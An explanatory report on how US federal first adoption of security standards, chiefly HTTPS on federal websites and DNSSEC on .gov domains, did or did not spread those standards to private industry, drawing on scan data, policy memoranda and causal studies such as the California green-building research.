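# How government first adoption has and has not spread security standards into industry

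## What government first adoption means and how it could spread a standard

A technical standard is a published specification that many organisations can follow, such as a way to encrypt web pages, a scheme for numbering the machines on a network, or a list of safeguards that a data centre must have. First adoption, or self-adoption, is when a government applies a standard to its own systems or purchases before most of industry has taken it up.

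The United States has tried government first adoption several times with internet technology. Since 2005 officials have told federal agencies to move their networks to IPv6 (an internet addressing system with far more addresses than the older IPv4), to sign their domain names with DNSSEC (digital signatures that let a computer check that an address record is genuine), and to serve their websites only over HTTPS (the encrypted and authenticated form of the protocol that carries web pages). Since 2011 the government has also run FedRAMP, which assesses a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result.

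Most of these orders would be worth issuing just to protect federal systems, but officials have often wanted industry to follow as well. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, wrote in its *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services* (2015) that federal investment in HTTPS "will support faster internet-wide adoption". The law firm Goodwin (2021) similarly predicted that companies that changed their practices for federal contracts because of a presidential order on software security would probably do the same for private customers. Both were predicting spillover, meaning private use of a standard, or support for it in commercial products, that would have come later or not at all without the government's action.

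### The government as operator and as buyer

A government can go first as an operator or as a buyer. As an operator, it changes things it runs itself, such as a website or an office network. As a buyer, it sets conditions that a company must meet to win or keep a contract, and the company then makes the change in its product or offices.

A government has more leverage over industry as a buyer than as a user of a standard. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, puts federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year and counts Microsoft and Google among the suppliers, alongside the defence firms. An agency that encrypts its own website can offer only an example, some experience and one more participant in the network.

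Officials have four main tools. OMB issues memoranda that tell agency heads what to do and usually by when. The Department of Homeland Security issues binding operational directives that order civilian agencies to take particular security steps. The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs how agencies buy, and a contract clause turns one of its requirements into a legal duty for the supplier that signs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical content, which by itself does not bind private companies.

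In 2002 Congress told NIST to write security standards for federal systems. One of the resulting documents sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact according to the damage a breach would do, another sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, and a third lists individual controls. OMB and contract clauses make these requirements mandatory.

### The routes a standard could take

Government buying can spread a standard most directly through the product itself. A supplier that has to meet a federal requirement may find it cheaper to build the feature once and ship it to every customer. In *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), OMB expected cloud companies to carry the improvements they make for FedRAMP into their core services, and it told the programme not to push them towards separate federal offerings. Improvements made only to a separate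 federal offering do not reach other customers.

Even when government and industry buy the same product, the standard may not spread if only government customers care about the certificate. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computing products. In the survey behind *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), some manufacturers said they went through it to sell to governments. *COMMAND* (2022), a paper on security mandates, describes both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, as little used outside government, and notes that nobody has ever mandated either one for consumer products. It also argues that Common Criteria may not improve security much, because meeting the scheme becomes largely a matter of paperwork and probably diverts effort from security itself.

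The wording of a tender can also weaken the effect of a purchasing requirement. *The effects of public procurement requirements and voluntary standards*, a study of 5,127 German firms, found that purchasing requirements and voluntary standards each made a firm more likely to introduce products with large environmental benefits. Their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, probably because tenders used the standard as a rigid threshold.

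Early orders can also pay for what a young market lacks, such as engineering work, test equipment and experienced staff, so that later customers find suppliers who already know how to do the job. This doesn't help later customers if the same costs recur with each installation, or if federal orders are too small to affect hiring. If supply cannot expand, government demand may raise prices and crowd out private buyers.

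A protocol is useful only between two parties who both have it, so the number of adopters matters more than the price. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) explain in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that a secure protocol can be cheap to install and still bring each adopter almost no benefit until others install it too. Ozment and Schechter (2006) modelled this problem, and policies that might overcome it, in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. A government that adopts early enlarges the network and may bring it to the size at which joining is worthwhile.

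It may also be far too small for that, especially against an entrenched rival. US and European authorities once mandated OSI, a family of network protocols designed by international standards bodies, but the mandates faded. Researchers and universities were already using TCP/IP, the protocols of today's internet, when the mandates came. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the OSI committees were themselves using email over TCP/IP.

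Agencies also publish material that companies can reuse. For the HTTPS requirement, OMB set up a public dashboard of agencies' progress and a website of technical guidance, and any company could read the guidance or copy the way OMB measured progress. But a dashboard that lists only federal websites puts no pressure on a bank, and guidance helps only an organisation that has already decided to act.

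Direct contact with agencies puts more pressure on organizations to adopt a standard. Contractors, state governments and banks exchange data with agencies, and if an agency accepts only the new standard, they must adopt it or lose the connection. But agencies rarely want to cut anyone off. OMB warned that web services that exchange data with other machines might need to migrate more slowly, because some of those machines could not make the change. When an agency makes this kind of exception, its partner does not have to upgrade.

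Finally, government can spread a standard by example. If companies hesitate because they doubt that a standard works at scale, a large agency that runs it without trouble can remove that doubt. This won't persuade a company that sees no benefit in the standard, and an agency that breaks its own website while adopting it gives companies more reason to doubt that it works.

### Compliance, product support and private use

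Judging whether any of this happened in a given case requires three separate measurements. Compliance is the share of agencies or federal systems that did what the mandate required. Product support means that commercial products include the standard, whether or not customers use it. Private use means that organisations outside government have turned it on.

The three can easily occur separately. Compliance can be nominal. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own security, and Schoemaker reports that a 2019 audit of nine of them found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Common Criteria has product support but little private use.

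A rise in all three after a mandate does not establish spillover, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the mandate. If private use of a standard was growing by ten points a year both before and after a mandate, the mandate may have added nothing. This problem applies to the HTTPS memorandum, in which OMB noted that many commercial organisations had already moved to HTTPS and that federal sites that did not convert would fall behind them. When a government is catching up with a trend, growth after it acts may be only the trend continuing.

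Government adoption can also appear to have spread a standard to industry when government and industry were responding to the same cause. A widely reported breach may alarm officials and company boards in the same month. A browser maker, or another gatekeeper whose rules others must meet to reach users, may press both groups at once.

The obvious remedy is to compare organisations that the mandate affected with similar ones that it did not. This is hard with federal mandates, since they cover all or most civilian agencies at once and any spillover would reach the whole American market. Foreign companies are a poor control group too, because they buy much of their software from the same suppliers and would get any product changes the mandate caused.

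Schoemaker makes the best-known claim for federal purchasing power, that the government's weight as a customer has made its cybersecurity framework the "de facto standard" worldwide. Schoemaker also holds that suppliers often extend federal requirements to the commercial side of their business, which is plausible. But *COMMAND* describes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as the exception among federal security rules, one that NIST wrote with private organisations in mind and left optional. If that is the framework Schoemaker means, companies may have adopted it because it was free and suited them rather than because the government was a large customer.

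### Green buildings in California

The best causal evidence comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard. Nearly all of these rules specified LEED, a certification scheme that the non-profit US Green Building Council started in 1998. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in those cities then registered more buildings for LEED.

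Simcoe and Toffel's data cover 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopted such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. They matched each adopting city with others that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a proxy for environmental preferences. They dropped cities with no good match, including the state's four largest, which left 26 adopters and 180 controls. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which they had not used for matching.

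Adopting cities gained 2.1 more private registrations for each year the rule had been in force. The authors call this a 30 percent increase, measured against an average of 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period. Cities that had no rule of their own but bordered an adopting city gained 0.15 registrations a year, or 12 percent. Secret favouritism towards green projects in a city's permit office could explain the gain in adopting cities, but could hardly explain the gain in their neighbours.

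A stricter test compared each city with itself before and after the rule. The estimate for the adopting cities stayed positive but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the estimate for their neighbours held up. Private registrations passed the check for prior trends, since they had not been rising faster in either group before the rules came in. Building professionals in the neighbouring cities failed it because they were already qualifying in LEED at a faster rate. The paper suggests that public debate ahead of a rule may have prompted them.

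Simcoe and Toffel also tried to find out how the rules produced this effect. Greener cities did not respond more strongly, as they should have if the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED. Small cities with few suppliers did not gain the most, as they should have if the rules had worked by lowering suppliers' prices.

The remaining explanation was a deadlock, in which developers wait for architects and contractors who know the standard while those professionals wait for developers who want it. To find something that changed the supply of professionals without directly affecting developers, the study used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, on the assumption that architects work across that distance but the influence of city politics does not extend that far. Increasing the number of qualified professionals nearby by a factor of about 2.7 led to 0.56 more private registrations.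 In the other direction, each private registration led to about three more professionals. A deadlock requires both effects to be positive, but finding them does not prove that there was one.

Few other studies are of this quality. *Rapid evidence review*, by What Works Growth, a British centre that assesses local economic policy, found 26 usable evaluations of public purchasing and gave five of them its higher grade of 4. Of those five, only the Californian study is about private organisations taking up a standard that government had required. None of the 26 concerns computer security.

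The closest study in software is of France, where the prime minister told government departments in September 2012 to favour open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) compares France with other European countries and estimates that the instruction added at least 49,000 contributions a month to public projects on GitHub, the main site for such code. It finds no measurable effect in Italy, which passed a similar law in August 2012 but never enforced it.

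Contributions are closer to product support than to private use. When Nagle directly estimated the effect on companies' use of open-source software, it was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. He inferred his published gain of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year indirectly, reasoning that the instruction raised contributions and contributions raised use. The French case therefore supports the idea that an enforced purchasing rule can change what people build, but it is weak evidence that other companies then adopt what is built.

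Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their California finding to markets where government buys little, where adopters gain little directly, or where the standard is already mature. For security standards, the first warning does not necessarily rule out purchased software. Nagle cites an estimate that governments supply up to 27 percent of software firms' revenue, about the same as the 26 percent government share that Simcoe and Toffel quote for maintenance and repair construction. But the warning is a strong reason to doubt that government can spread a standard by adopting it on its own websites and domain names, which are a tiny share of the internet's.

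The second and more serious warning is that a company that secures its domain records gains nothing comparable to what a building's owner gains from certification. Certified buildings earn rents three to five percent higher, and their owners can display a plaque. Securing domain records benefits a company's customers only if somebody else's equipment checks the signatures. HTTPS was also a mature standard, having been in commercial use for some twenty years when OMB required it. The Californian result applies best to a standard that private buyers already have some reason to want, and whose adoption is held up mainly because suppliers and trained staff are waiting for the first large customer.

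## HTTPS on federal websites

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone who controls part of the route, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can read the page and change it on the way. HTTPS prevents both by carrying the traffic inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol that encrypts the connection and checks that the server belongs to the domain name in the address bar. An eavesdropper cannot see what visitors type into forms, which of a site's pages they read, or the cookies that keep them logged in, but can still see which domain they visit and roughly how much data passes. HTTPS also does not protect a server that someone has already broken into.

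The identity check relies on a certificate, a file in which an outside organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the site's owner controls the domain. Browsers come with a list of accepted authorities. An owner has to apply to one of them, prove control of the domain (such as by placing a particular file on the site), install the certificate and renew it before it expires. Most authorities charge a yearly fee. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports that GoDaddy, a large seller of domains and hosting, charged $60 for the simplest certificate for one domain and $199 for the one with the most thorough background check.

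The labour of moving a site to HTTPS can cost more than the certificate. Pages often load images, scripts and fonts from other addresses, and browsers block many of these items if they arrive over plain HTTP on a secure page. The site's owner has to find and fix each one, and OMB warned agencies that on some sites this would take longer than any other part of the move.

Even if a site supports HTTPS, a visitor who types its address without the "https" prefix may begin with an unencrypted request, which an attacker can intercept before the site redirects it. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) largely fixes this. The site instructs the browser to refuse unencrypted connections to it for a set period, during which the browser also stops visitors from clicking past certificate warnings. An attacker who intercepts the first visit can still strip out the instruction, so the major browsers also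 carry a "preload list" of domains to which they apply HSTS from the start. Putting a parent domain on the list covers all its subdomains.

### The federal orders

The federal effort began with 18F, a digital services team in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. In February 2015, 18F put the first 20 .gov domains on the preload list. When regular scans began that June, only 2 percent of federal parent domains used HSTS, and those 20 made up most or all of that 2 percent.

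On 8 June 2015, OMB issued memorandum M-15-13, which required agencies to put every public website and web service behind HTTPS with HSTS by 31 December 2016. New sites had to comply from launch, and sites with personal data, sensitive content or heavy traffic had to move first. Internal networks were exempt, although OMB encouraged HTTPS there too. Before the memorandum, each agency had decided for itself which content was sensitive enough to encrypt. OMB ended that by declaring all browsing private. It justified the requirement as a way to protect visitors. It also predicted, in one sentence, faster HTTPS adoption across the internet, but did not explain how federal websites would bring that about.

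The memorandum kept an older order on DNSSEC in force. DNSSEC is the rival way of making sure a visitor reaches the real site, but OMB pointed out that it protects only the address lookup, not the connection that follows.

GSA ran the public dashboard of agencies' progress, and the Department of Homeland Security sent its own scan results to each agency's chief information security officer. The work was unfinished when the deadline passed. On 16 October 2017 the department issued a binding order to every executive branch agency, announced in its *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 18–01* (2017).

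The web part of the order largely repeated what OMB had asked for more than two years earlier. *BOD 18-01*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now publishes, gave agencies 120 days to put all public sites behind HTTPS with HSTS. It also told them to submit a list of domains that could go on the preload list, and it set separate rules for email. According to CISA's guidance sheet *Enhance Email & Web Security*, the recommended web changes would have dealt with seven of the ten most common vulnerabilities its scanners were finding at the time.

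### How far agencies complied

In January 2017, 18F published the results of its scans. Nobody has a complete list of federal websites, and most large agencies lack a list even of their own, so 18F started from GSA's official list of federal .gov domains. That list includes parent domains such as gsa.gov but not subdomains such as 18f.gsa.gov. 18F compiled a list of subdomains from a federal web analytics programme, a public certificate database and a web archive's records. After dropping addresses that did not respond, it had about 1,000 parent domains, which it had scanned roughly weekly since June 2015, and about 26,000 subdomains, which it had only recently begun to scan. It excluded military sites and federal sites outside .gov.

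The scans recorded whether a site supported HTTPS, whether it enforced HTTPS by redirecting HTTP visitors, and whether it used HSTS with a period of at least a year. Among parent domains, HSTS use rose from 2 percent to 43 percent in 18 months. FedScoop reported in *Three-quarters of executive-branch parent .gov domains now support HTTPS, 18F says* that about 75 percent of parent domains supported HTTPS. Subdomains did worse, partly because many are abandoned or exist only for testing.

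18F also weighted sites by traffic, since a count of domains gives a rarely visited site the same weight as the White House site. It examined about 1,700 .gov websites that had each received at least 1,000 visits in the previous 30 days, for a total of 475 million visits. FedScoop reported that 77 percent of those visits went to sites that supported HTTPS, 66 percent to sites that enforced it and 58 percent to sites with HSTS.

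The government missed the memorandum's deadline, since OMB had asked for HSTS everywhere by the end of 2016 and 57 percent of parent domains did not have it. But the change over 18 months was large, and 18F concluded that the government had overtaken the private sector. It compared the federal results with an October 2016 scan of the million most popular websites by April King of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In that scan, 33 percent of sites supported HTTPS, 13 percent enforced it and 3 percent used HSTS.

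The comparison is less favourable to the government than it looks. 18F said the top million websites' figures were about the same as those for federal domains when the policy began. If so, federal domains were already some 16 months ahead of the average popular website in the summer of 2015, and trailed only large commercial sites.

The top million also includes many blogs and small businesses with no technical staff. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that 40 percent of the top million sites supported HTTPS in February 2017, as did 60 percent of the top 10,000 and 70 percent of the top 1,000. The federal lead on basic support shrinks to about five points compared with the top 1,000. Even that figure is uncertain because the two scanners used different tests. 18F counted a site as supporting HTTPS even if its certificate came from an authority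 that browsers do not accept, while Mozilla's scanner required a valid certificate. But 18F disqualified sites that sent visitors back to HTTP, and Mozilla did not.

The federal lead on enforcement and HSTS is better supported. The paper by Felt and colleagues, which King co-authored, reports that 8 percent of the top million sites enforced HTTPS in October 2016, lower than the 13 percent that 18F quoted. HSTS was in use on 43 percent of federal sites and 3 percent of the top million, even though 18F required a longer HSTS period than Mozilla did.

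18F also asked whether agencies would have made this progress without an order, given how fast the rest of the web was moving. Its best evidence that they would not have is the timing. Adoption, especially of HSTS, rose sharply in December 2016, the last month before the federal deadline, and a general trend towards encryption would not produce such a jump. GSA staff also saw many more federal employees working on HTTPS after the policy came out, and they answered technical questions from agencies that wanted to improve their monitoring results. GSA was judging a programme it had helped to run, but the scan data were public and the pattern is hard to explain in any other way.

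Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. Hsiao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Cyber Autonomy on Government Websites*, scanned the 100 most popular government sites in each G7 country in September 2017 and August 2018. In 2017 the United States led with 97 percent of its sites on HTTPS, followed by Britain with 81 percent. Both governments had set deadlines in 2016. No other country exceeded Germany's 57 percent. In January 2018 Germany published a guideline that described federal bodies as obliged to encrypt, and by August it had reached 90 percent. Germany gained 33 points between the two scans, while Canada, France, Italy and Japan gained 14.5 on average.

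One country in one year is limited evidence, but a survey by the same researchers suggests that some technicians wait for an order. They asked technicians who maintained government websites in Taiwan why they had not fully moved to HTTPS. Six of 23 said the main reason was that no supervising agency had told them to.

In August 2018, about six months after the Homeland Security deadline, 17 of the 100 most popular American government sites still lacked HSTS. *Accept the Risk and Continue* (Singanamalla, Jang and colleagues, 2020) found valid HTTPS on 81 percent of American government sites in April 2020. That figure does not measure federal compliance, because it includes state, local and tribal sites, and M-15-13 did not bind states, counties or cities.

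The same study found a much lower rate worldwide, with valid HTTPS on only 28 percent of 135,408 government sites. Singanamalla and colleagues also found valid HTTPS on about 30 percent of the roughly 12,000 government sites ranked among the world's top million, compared with about 55 percent of a sample of other sites of similar popularity. Lam, Anderson and colleagues later scanned a larger list of sites for *On the (In)Security of Government Web and Mail Infrastructure* and found that about a quarter of government websites still had no TLS.

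The worldwide gap between government and commercial sites makes the American order, M-15-13, look more effective. Whatever pushed commercial sites towards encryption had much less effect on government sites, and without the order many federal sites would probably have lagged too. The gap also counts against the idea that governments led the way, since in most of the world they slowly followed commercial sites.

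### Private sites were already moving

OMB's prediction was about websites outside the federal government, and after 2015 the private web did move toward HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020.

But the rise began before the memorandum. Felt and colleagues plotted Chrome's figures from July 2014, 11 months before OMB acted, and found consistent growth to February 2017, apart from dips at weekends and holidays. They mention no change of pace after June 2015. Measurements of a network link in Japan show HTTPS rising from around 20 percent of web traffic in January 2014 to around 40 percent three years later. An older study that Felt and colleagues cite found that the number of top-million sites with certificates grew by 23 percent between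 2012 and 2013.

HTTPS adoption might have leveled off without the memorandum. But to credit the memorandum, we would want some evidence of how it influenced private site owners, and it seems unlikely to have done so in the usual ways.

Major browsers and web server programs had supported HTTPS for many years, as Mirian and colleagues note, so government could not bring about that support. Because every visitor's browser already supported HTTPS, a site that switched it on protected its visitors the same day, without waiting for anyone else.

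Federal demand was also too small to change the market for certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues free certificates, had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Even if each of the 27,000 federal domains and subdomains in 18F's scans had needed its own certificate, the total would have been only a little over 0.1 percent of that number.

The federal government could hardly have set an example for industry, since many large commercial sites had adopted HTTPS first. Felt and colleagues trace the industry's campaign for HTTPS to the public exposure of widespread tampering and surveillance on the internet. To justify its order, OMB cited the risk of interception and existing recommendations from internet standards bodies and browser makers. Government and industry were responding to the same events and, in part, to the same advocates.

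Comparing countries is another, weak test, because the same few American companies are popular almost everywhere. If a federal order spread HTTPS to private sites, the effect should be strongest in the United States. In February 2017, 81 percent of the 100 sites most popular with Americans supported HTTPS and 18 percent used it by default. The figures for Germany were 86 and 27 percent, and for Mexico 80 and 19 percent. However, Americans loaded a larger share of their pages over HTTPS than people in other large countries, with India and Mexico close behind.

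Felt and colleagues listed the OMB memorandum among several efforts to promote HTTPS, and they took the overall trend as a sign that those efforts were working. But they attributed the growth among top sites to public demand and to new browser features that only work over HTTPS. For smaller sites, they credited Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms, such as Squarespace, that had begun to support HTTPS for their customers.

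### What changed for a site owner

Before these changes, a small shop had little reason to use HTTPS on its website. It had to buy and install a certificate, remember to renew it, and fix any images that broke. HTTPS made its customers safer, but few of them could tell, and the shop's sales did not rise.

Let's Encrypt made certificates free and much less work to obtain. It issues them automatically, and a companion program called certbot can fetch and install one with a single command on the most common web servers. Small sites responded much more than large ones. Mirian and colleagues examined the top million sites as of August 2017, comparing the 10,000 most popular with the remaining 990,000, which they called the "longtail". Let's Encrypt had issued 17 percent of the longtail's certificates and 4 percent of the top sites'. Among sites that had changed certificate authority in the previous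 two years, 29 percent of longtail sites moved to Let's Encrypt, against about 8 percent of top sites. Switching takes effort, so a site that leaves a paid supplier for a free one probably cares about the price.

Even when certificates are free, site owners have to set up HTTPS, and many never did. Mirian and colleagues found almost no relationship between a site having HTTPS and running on server software that certbot supported. A site's age and the date of its last update were also poor predictors of whether it had HTTPS.

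HTTPS adoption was much more closely related to the choice of hosting company. Of the longtail sites on Cloudflare, which sits between a website and its visitors and turns on HTTPS by default for free, 81 percent had valid HTTPS. The figure was 24 percent on GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS on most of its plans, and 25 percent for sites that ran their own servers. To see what customers faced, the researchers opened accounts with eight popular providers and built a website on each of their services. Three of the five providers with the highest adoption turned HTTPS on automatically on at least some of their services.

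These are correlations, and customers who care about security may choose hosts that offer it. The match is also imperfect. OVH, a French host, installed certificates automatically on new sites and still reached only 49 percent of its longtail customers, perhaps because many of their sites were older than the feature. Even so, a few large hosts could raise adoption more than persuading hundreds of thousands of site owners one at a time. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosts of longtail sites moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption in the longtail would reach 69 percent, compared with 40 percent at the time by the count they used for this calculation and 45 percent by their main count.

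While the cost was falling, browser makers and Google's search engine gave site owners reasons to adopt HTTPS. Google began to use HTTPS as a small factor in ranking search results, so a business that depended on search might rank slightly lower if it stayed on HTTP. Browsers reserved certain new features for HTTPS sites. Some also supported faster versions of the web protocol only over HTTPS, so switching could make a site faster. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome started to warn people about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page. Chrome later showed the words "Not Secure" beside the address of HTTP pages generally.

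This shifted the consequences of inaction from visitors, who had borne them unknowingly, to site owners. A shop that stayed on HTTP now had a warning next to its checkout form, and the fix was free. Neither Felt and colleagues nor Mirian and colleagues measured how much each change contributed, so the warnings may have mattered less than the free certificates, or more. The two studies do support the conclusion that the changes that mattered came from browser makers, certificate authorities and hosting companies.

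With HTTPS, the private sector's tools made federal compliance easier, the opposite of what OMB had predicted. In its advice for 2017, 18F urged agencies to use cheap or free certificates that they could renew automatically, and to put as many domains as possible on the browsers' preload list. It had found that expensive certificates slowed agencies down and brought little or no security benefit. By 2020 Let's Encrypt was the most common certificate authority among American government sites.

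### What the government added

The clearest federal contribution to the wider web was pshtt, a scanner that the Department of Homeland Security and GSA wrote to check agencies' compliance and released as open source. It tries each site over HTTP and HTTPS, with and without the "www" prefix, and records how the site responds. Mirian and colleagues adapted pshtt to survey the top million sites, adding a check for mismatched names in certificates and giving slow sites more time to respond. Their findings about cost and hosting therefore rest partly on federal code. The scanner helped researchers understand HTTPS adoption, though that is very different from causing it.

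CISA's *Enhanced Email and Web Security* turns the 2017 directive into a guide for organisations outside the federal government, with lessons learned and additional advice. But by October 2017 most of the 10,000 most popular sites already used HTTPS. The owners of smaller sites, who needed the most help, were unlikely to look for a federal directive when their hosting company could set up HTTPS for them.

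Federal purchasing might have had more effect if agencies had demanded automatic HTTPS from the hosts that small businesses use. But OMB's order applied to agencies' own sites, and few of them ran on those hosts. In the 2020 study, only 13 percent of American government sites at all levels were on large public clouds or content delivery networks like Cloudflare.

The strongest case for spillover is that federal sites helped bring the whole web closer to the point at which browsers could warn users about HTTP. Browser makers hesitate to do this while HTTP is common, because people who see warnings all day learn to ignore them. Felt and colleagues argued in 2017 that more HTTPS in East Asia, where use was low, would let browser makers be more aggressive everywhere, and the same logic applies to federal websites. Those sites received 475 million visits a month, but Chrome alone was recording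 billions of page loads across the web, so they can have brought that point forward only slightly.

### Chrome's warning in 2026

The growth in HTTPS largely stopped around 2020, when adoption was close to complete. Most of the remaining HTTP traffic in 2025 went to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company's intranet. No authority can issue a trusted certificate for an address like 192.168.0.1, because thousands of networks use it and nobody uniquely owns it. Thompson and colleagues reported in October 2025 that, excluding private addresses, HTTPS carried nearly 97 percent of Chrome's page loads on Linux, 98 percent on Windows and over 99 percent on Android and Mac.

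The few percent of traffic that remained unencrypted still left users open to attack, since a single unencrypted request is enough to redirect someone to a malicious page. Google therefore announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. Chrome had offered this as an optional setting since 2022. Before making it the default, Google tested it on a small percentage of users and found that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

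The change took effect as planned. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on 21 October 2026, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, that the warning was on by default for all Chrome users. They explained that the older "Not Secure" label had never been enough because people overlook it, it cannot appear on pages that redirect in a fraction of a second, and it comes only after the connection has exposed the visitor's data.

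*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome asks users for permission before opening an insecure site for the first time, and they can still choose to continue. It does not ask again unless they have stayed away from the site for two weeks or more. Private addresses are exempt. According to early figures from Google, nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. Google says that Chrome is the first browser to do this by default and hopes that others will follow.

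In the year before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic and expected them to switch before the warning arrived. Thompson and colleagues wrote that for many of these companies, switching was not especially hard but had not received attention. 18F had seen much the same in agencies, which left much of the work until the last month before their deadline. OMB could set such a deadline only for federal sites, but the maker of a widely used browser could set one for every public website.

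## DNSSEC on federal domain names

Before a browser can check a website's certificate, it has to find the server through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as usa.gov into a numerical address. The browser sends the name to a resolver, a computer that the user's internet provider usually runs. The resolver queries a root server to find the .gov servers, a .gov server to find usa.gov's own servers, and one of those to get the address. It then keeps the answer in a cache for a set time to reuse for other customers.

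DNS, as designed in the 1980s, gave resolvers very little means of telling a genuine answer from a forged one. If an attacker's forged reply reaches the resolver before the genuine one, the resolver stores the false address and returns it to every customer who asks until it expires. This attack, called cache poisoning, can send someone who types their bank's name correctly to the attacker's copy of the site.

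A researcher reported the problem in 1990, but for years the attack looked hard to carry out. The attacker had to guess a number between 0 and 65,535 that the resolver attached to each question, and after a failed guess had to wait for the cached answer to expire before trying again. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. An attacker could ask the resolver for a series of names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, and send many forged replies to each question. Every forged reply also carried a false address for the servers of example.com, so one correct guess gave the attacker control of the resolver's answers for the whole domain. That summer, software makers released patches that made guessing much harder, but forgery was still possible.

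### How signing and validation work

With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key in the DNS and signs the domain's records with the private key. A resolver can then check the signatures with the public key. Since an attacker could forge the public key too, the parent domain has to authenticate it. The .gov servers publish a fingerprint of usa.gov's key, called a delegation signer or DS record, and sign it with .gov's key. The root servers do the same for .gov.

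The resolver starts with the root's public key, which its operator installed in advance. It uses that key to check the fingerprint for .gov, uses .gov's key to check the fingerprint for usa.gov, and uses usa.gov's key to check the address. If every check succeeds, it passes the address on. If the root has a fingerprint for .gov and .gov has one for usa.gov, but a signature is missing, expired or wrong, the resolver returns an error and the user cannot reach the site. If a domain's parent has no fingerprint for it, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts whatever answer it gets.

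A DNSSEC signature protects users from forged addresses only if their resolver checks it. Validation, in turn, requires extra lookups and protects a resolver's customers only when they visit signed domains. Signing can even leave a domain owner worse off, because a mistake in the signatures stops users of validating resolvers from reaching the site, while an unsigned competitor's site keeps working.

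### The 2008 memorandum

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, published the current version of DNSSEC in 2005, but very few domain owners used it. NIST's catalogue of security controls already prescribed first steps for federal systems of moderate or high impact. On 22 August 2008, weeks after Kaminsky presented his attack, OMB extended the requirement to all federal systems in memorandum M-08-23, *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure* (Evans, 2008). In it, Karen Evans, the OMB official responsible for federal information technology, set deadlines of January 2009 for signing .gov itself and December 2009 for signing every agency's .gov domains. She also gave agencies two weeks to submit draft plans listing their domains, the operators of their DNS servers and any obstacles to deployment.

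Evans wrote only about protecting federal systems, but others predicted that industry would follow. Four days after the memorandum, Kevin Oberman, a network engineer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, posted *US government mandates? use of DNSSEC by federal agencies* to a mailing list for network operators. Oberman (2008) expected the memorandum to increase the pressure on Verisign, the company that runs .com, and thought OMB might even get the root signed.

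Verisign signed .com in March 2011. Route Fifty's *Internet security hits major milestone, as .com signs on* described this as a step towards the critical mass that would make validation common. Sean Leach, Verisign's vice president of technology, said that internet providers and large companies now had to turn on validation.

### Agencies sign, slowly

The government signed .gov in February 2009, a month late, and most agencies then missed the deadline for signing their own domains by years. In Route Fifty's *How NIST put DNSsec into play* (2009), Scott Rose, a computer scientist at NIST, warned of "a steep learning curve". The security company Internet Identity tested 1,185 federal domains in mid-September 2010, nine months after the deadline, and found working signatures on only 421, according to Dark Reading's *New report shows DNSSEC adoption slow within the .gov community*. Route Fifty's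 *DNSSEC spreads slowly through government domains* (2010) reports that 38 percent had signatures of some kind, including 2 percent with faulty ones.

*Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012) attributes part of the delay to poor coordination. Some agencies ran their own DNS servers and others paid commercial hosts, so no single set of instructions worked for everyone. In April 2011 a group of federal technology chiefs set up a "Tiger Team" to train administrators, and the Department of Homeland Security began scanning agencies' domains. The department sent results weekly to administrators and monthly to their chief information officers. By late March 2012, 910 federal domains, or 54 percent, had signatures that a resolver could trace back to .gov.

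By October 2014, the share of federal domains signed with DNSSEC had settled at about 82 percent, according to *DNSSEC Deployment in the .gov TLD* (Rose, 2014). Agencies had meanwhile cut the number of federal domains from more than 1,700 to 1,393, which raised the percentage, but the number of signed domains also rose, from 910 to about 1,140.

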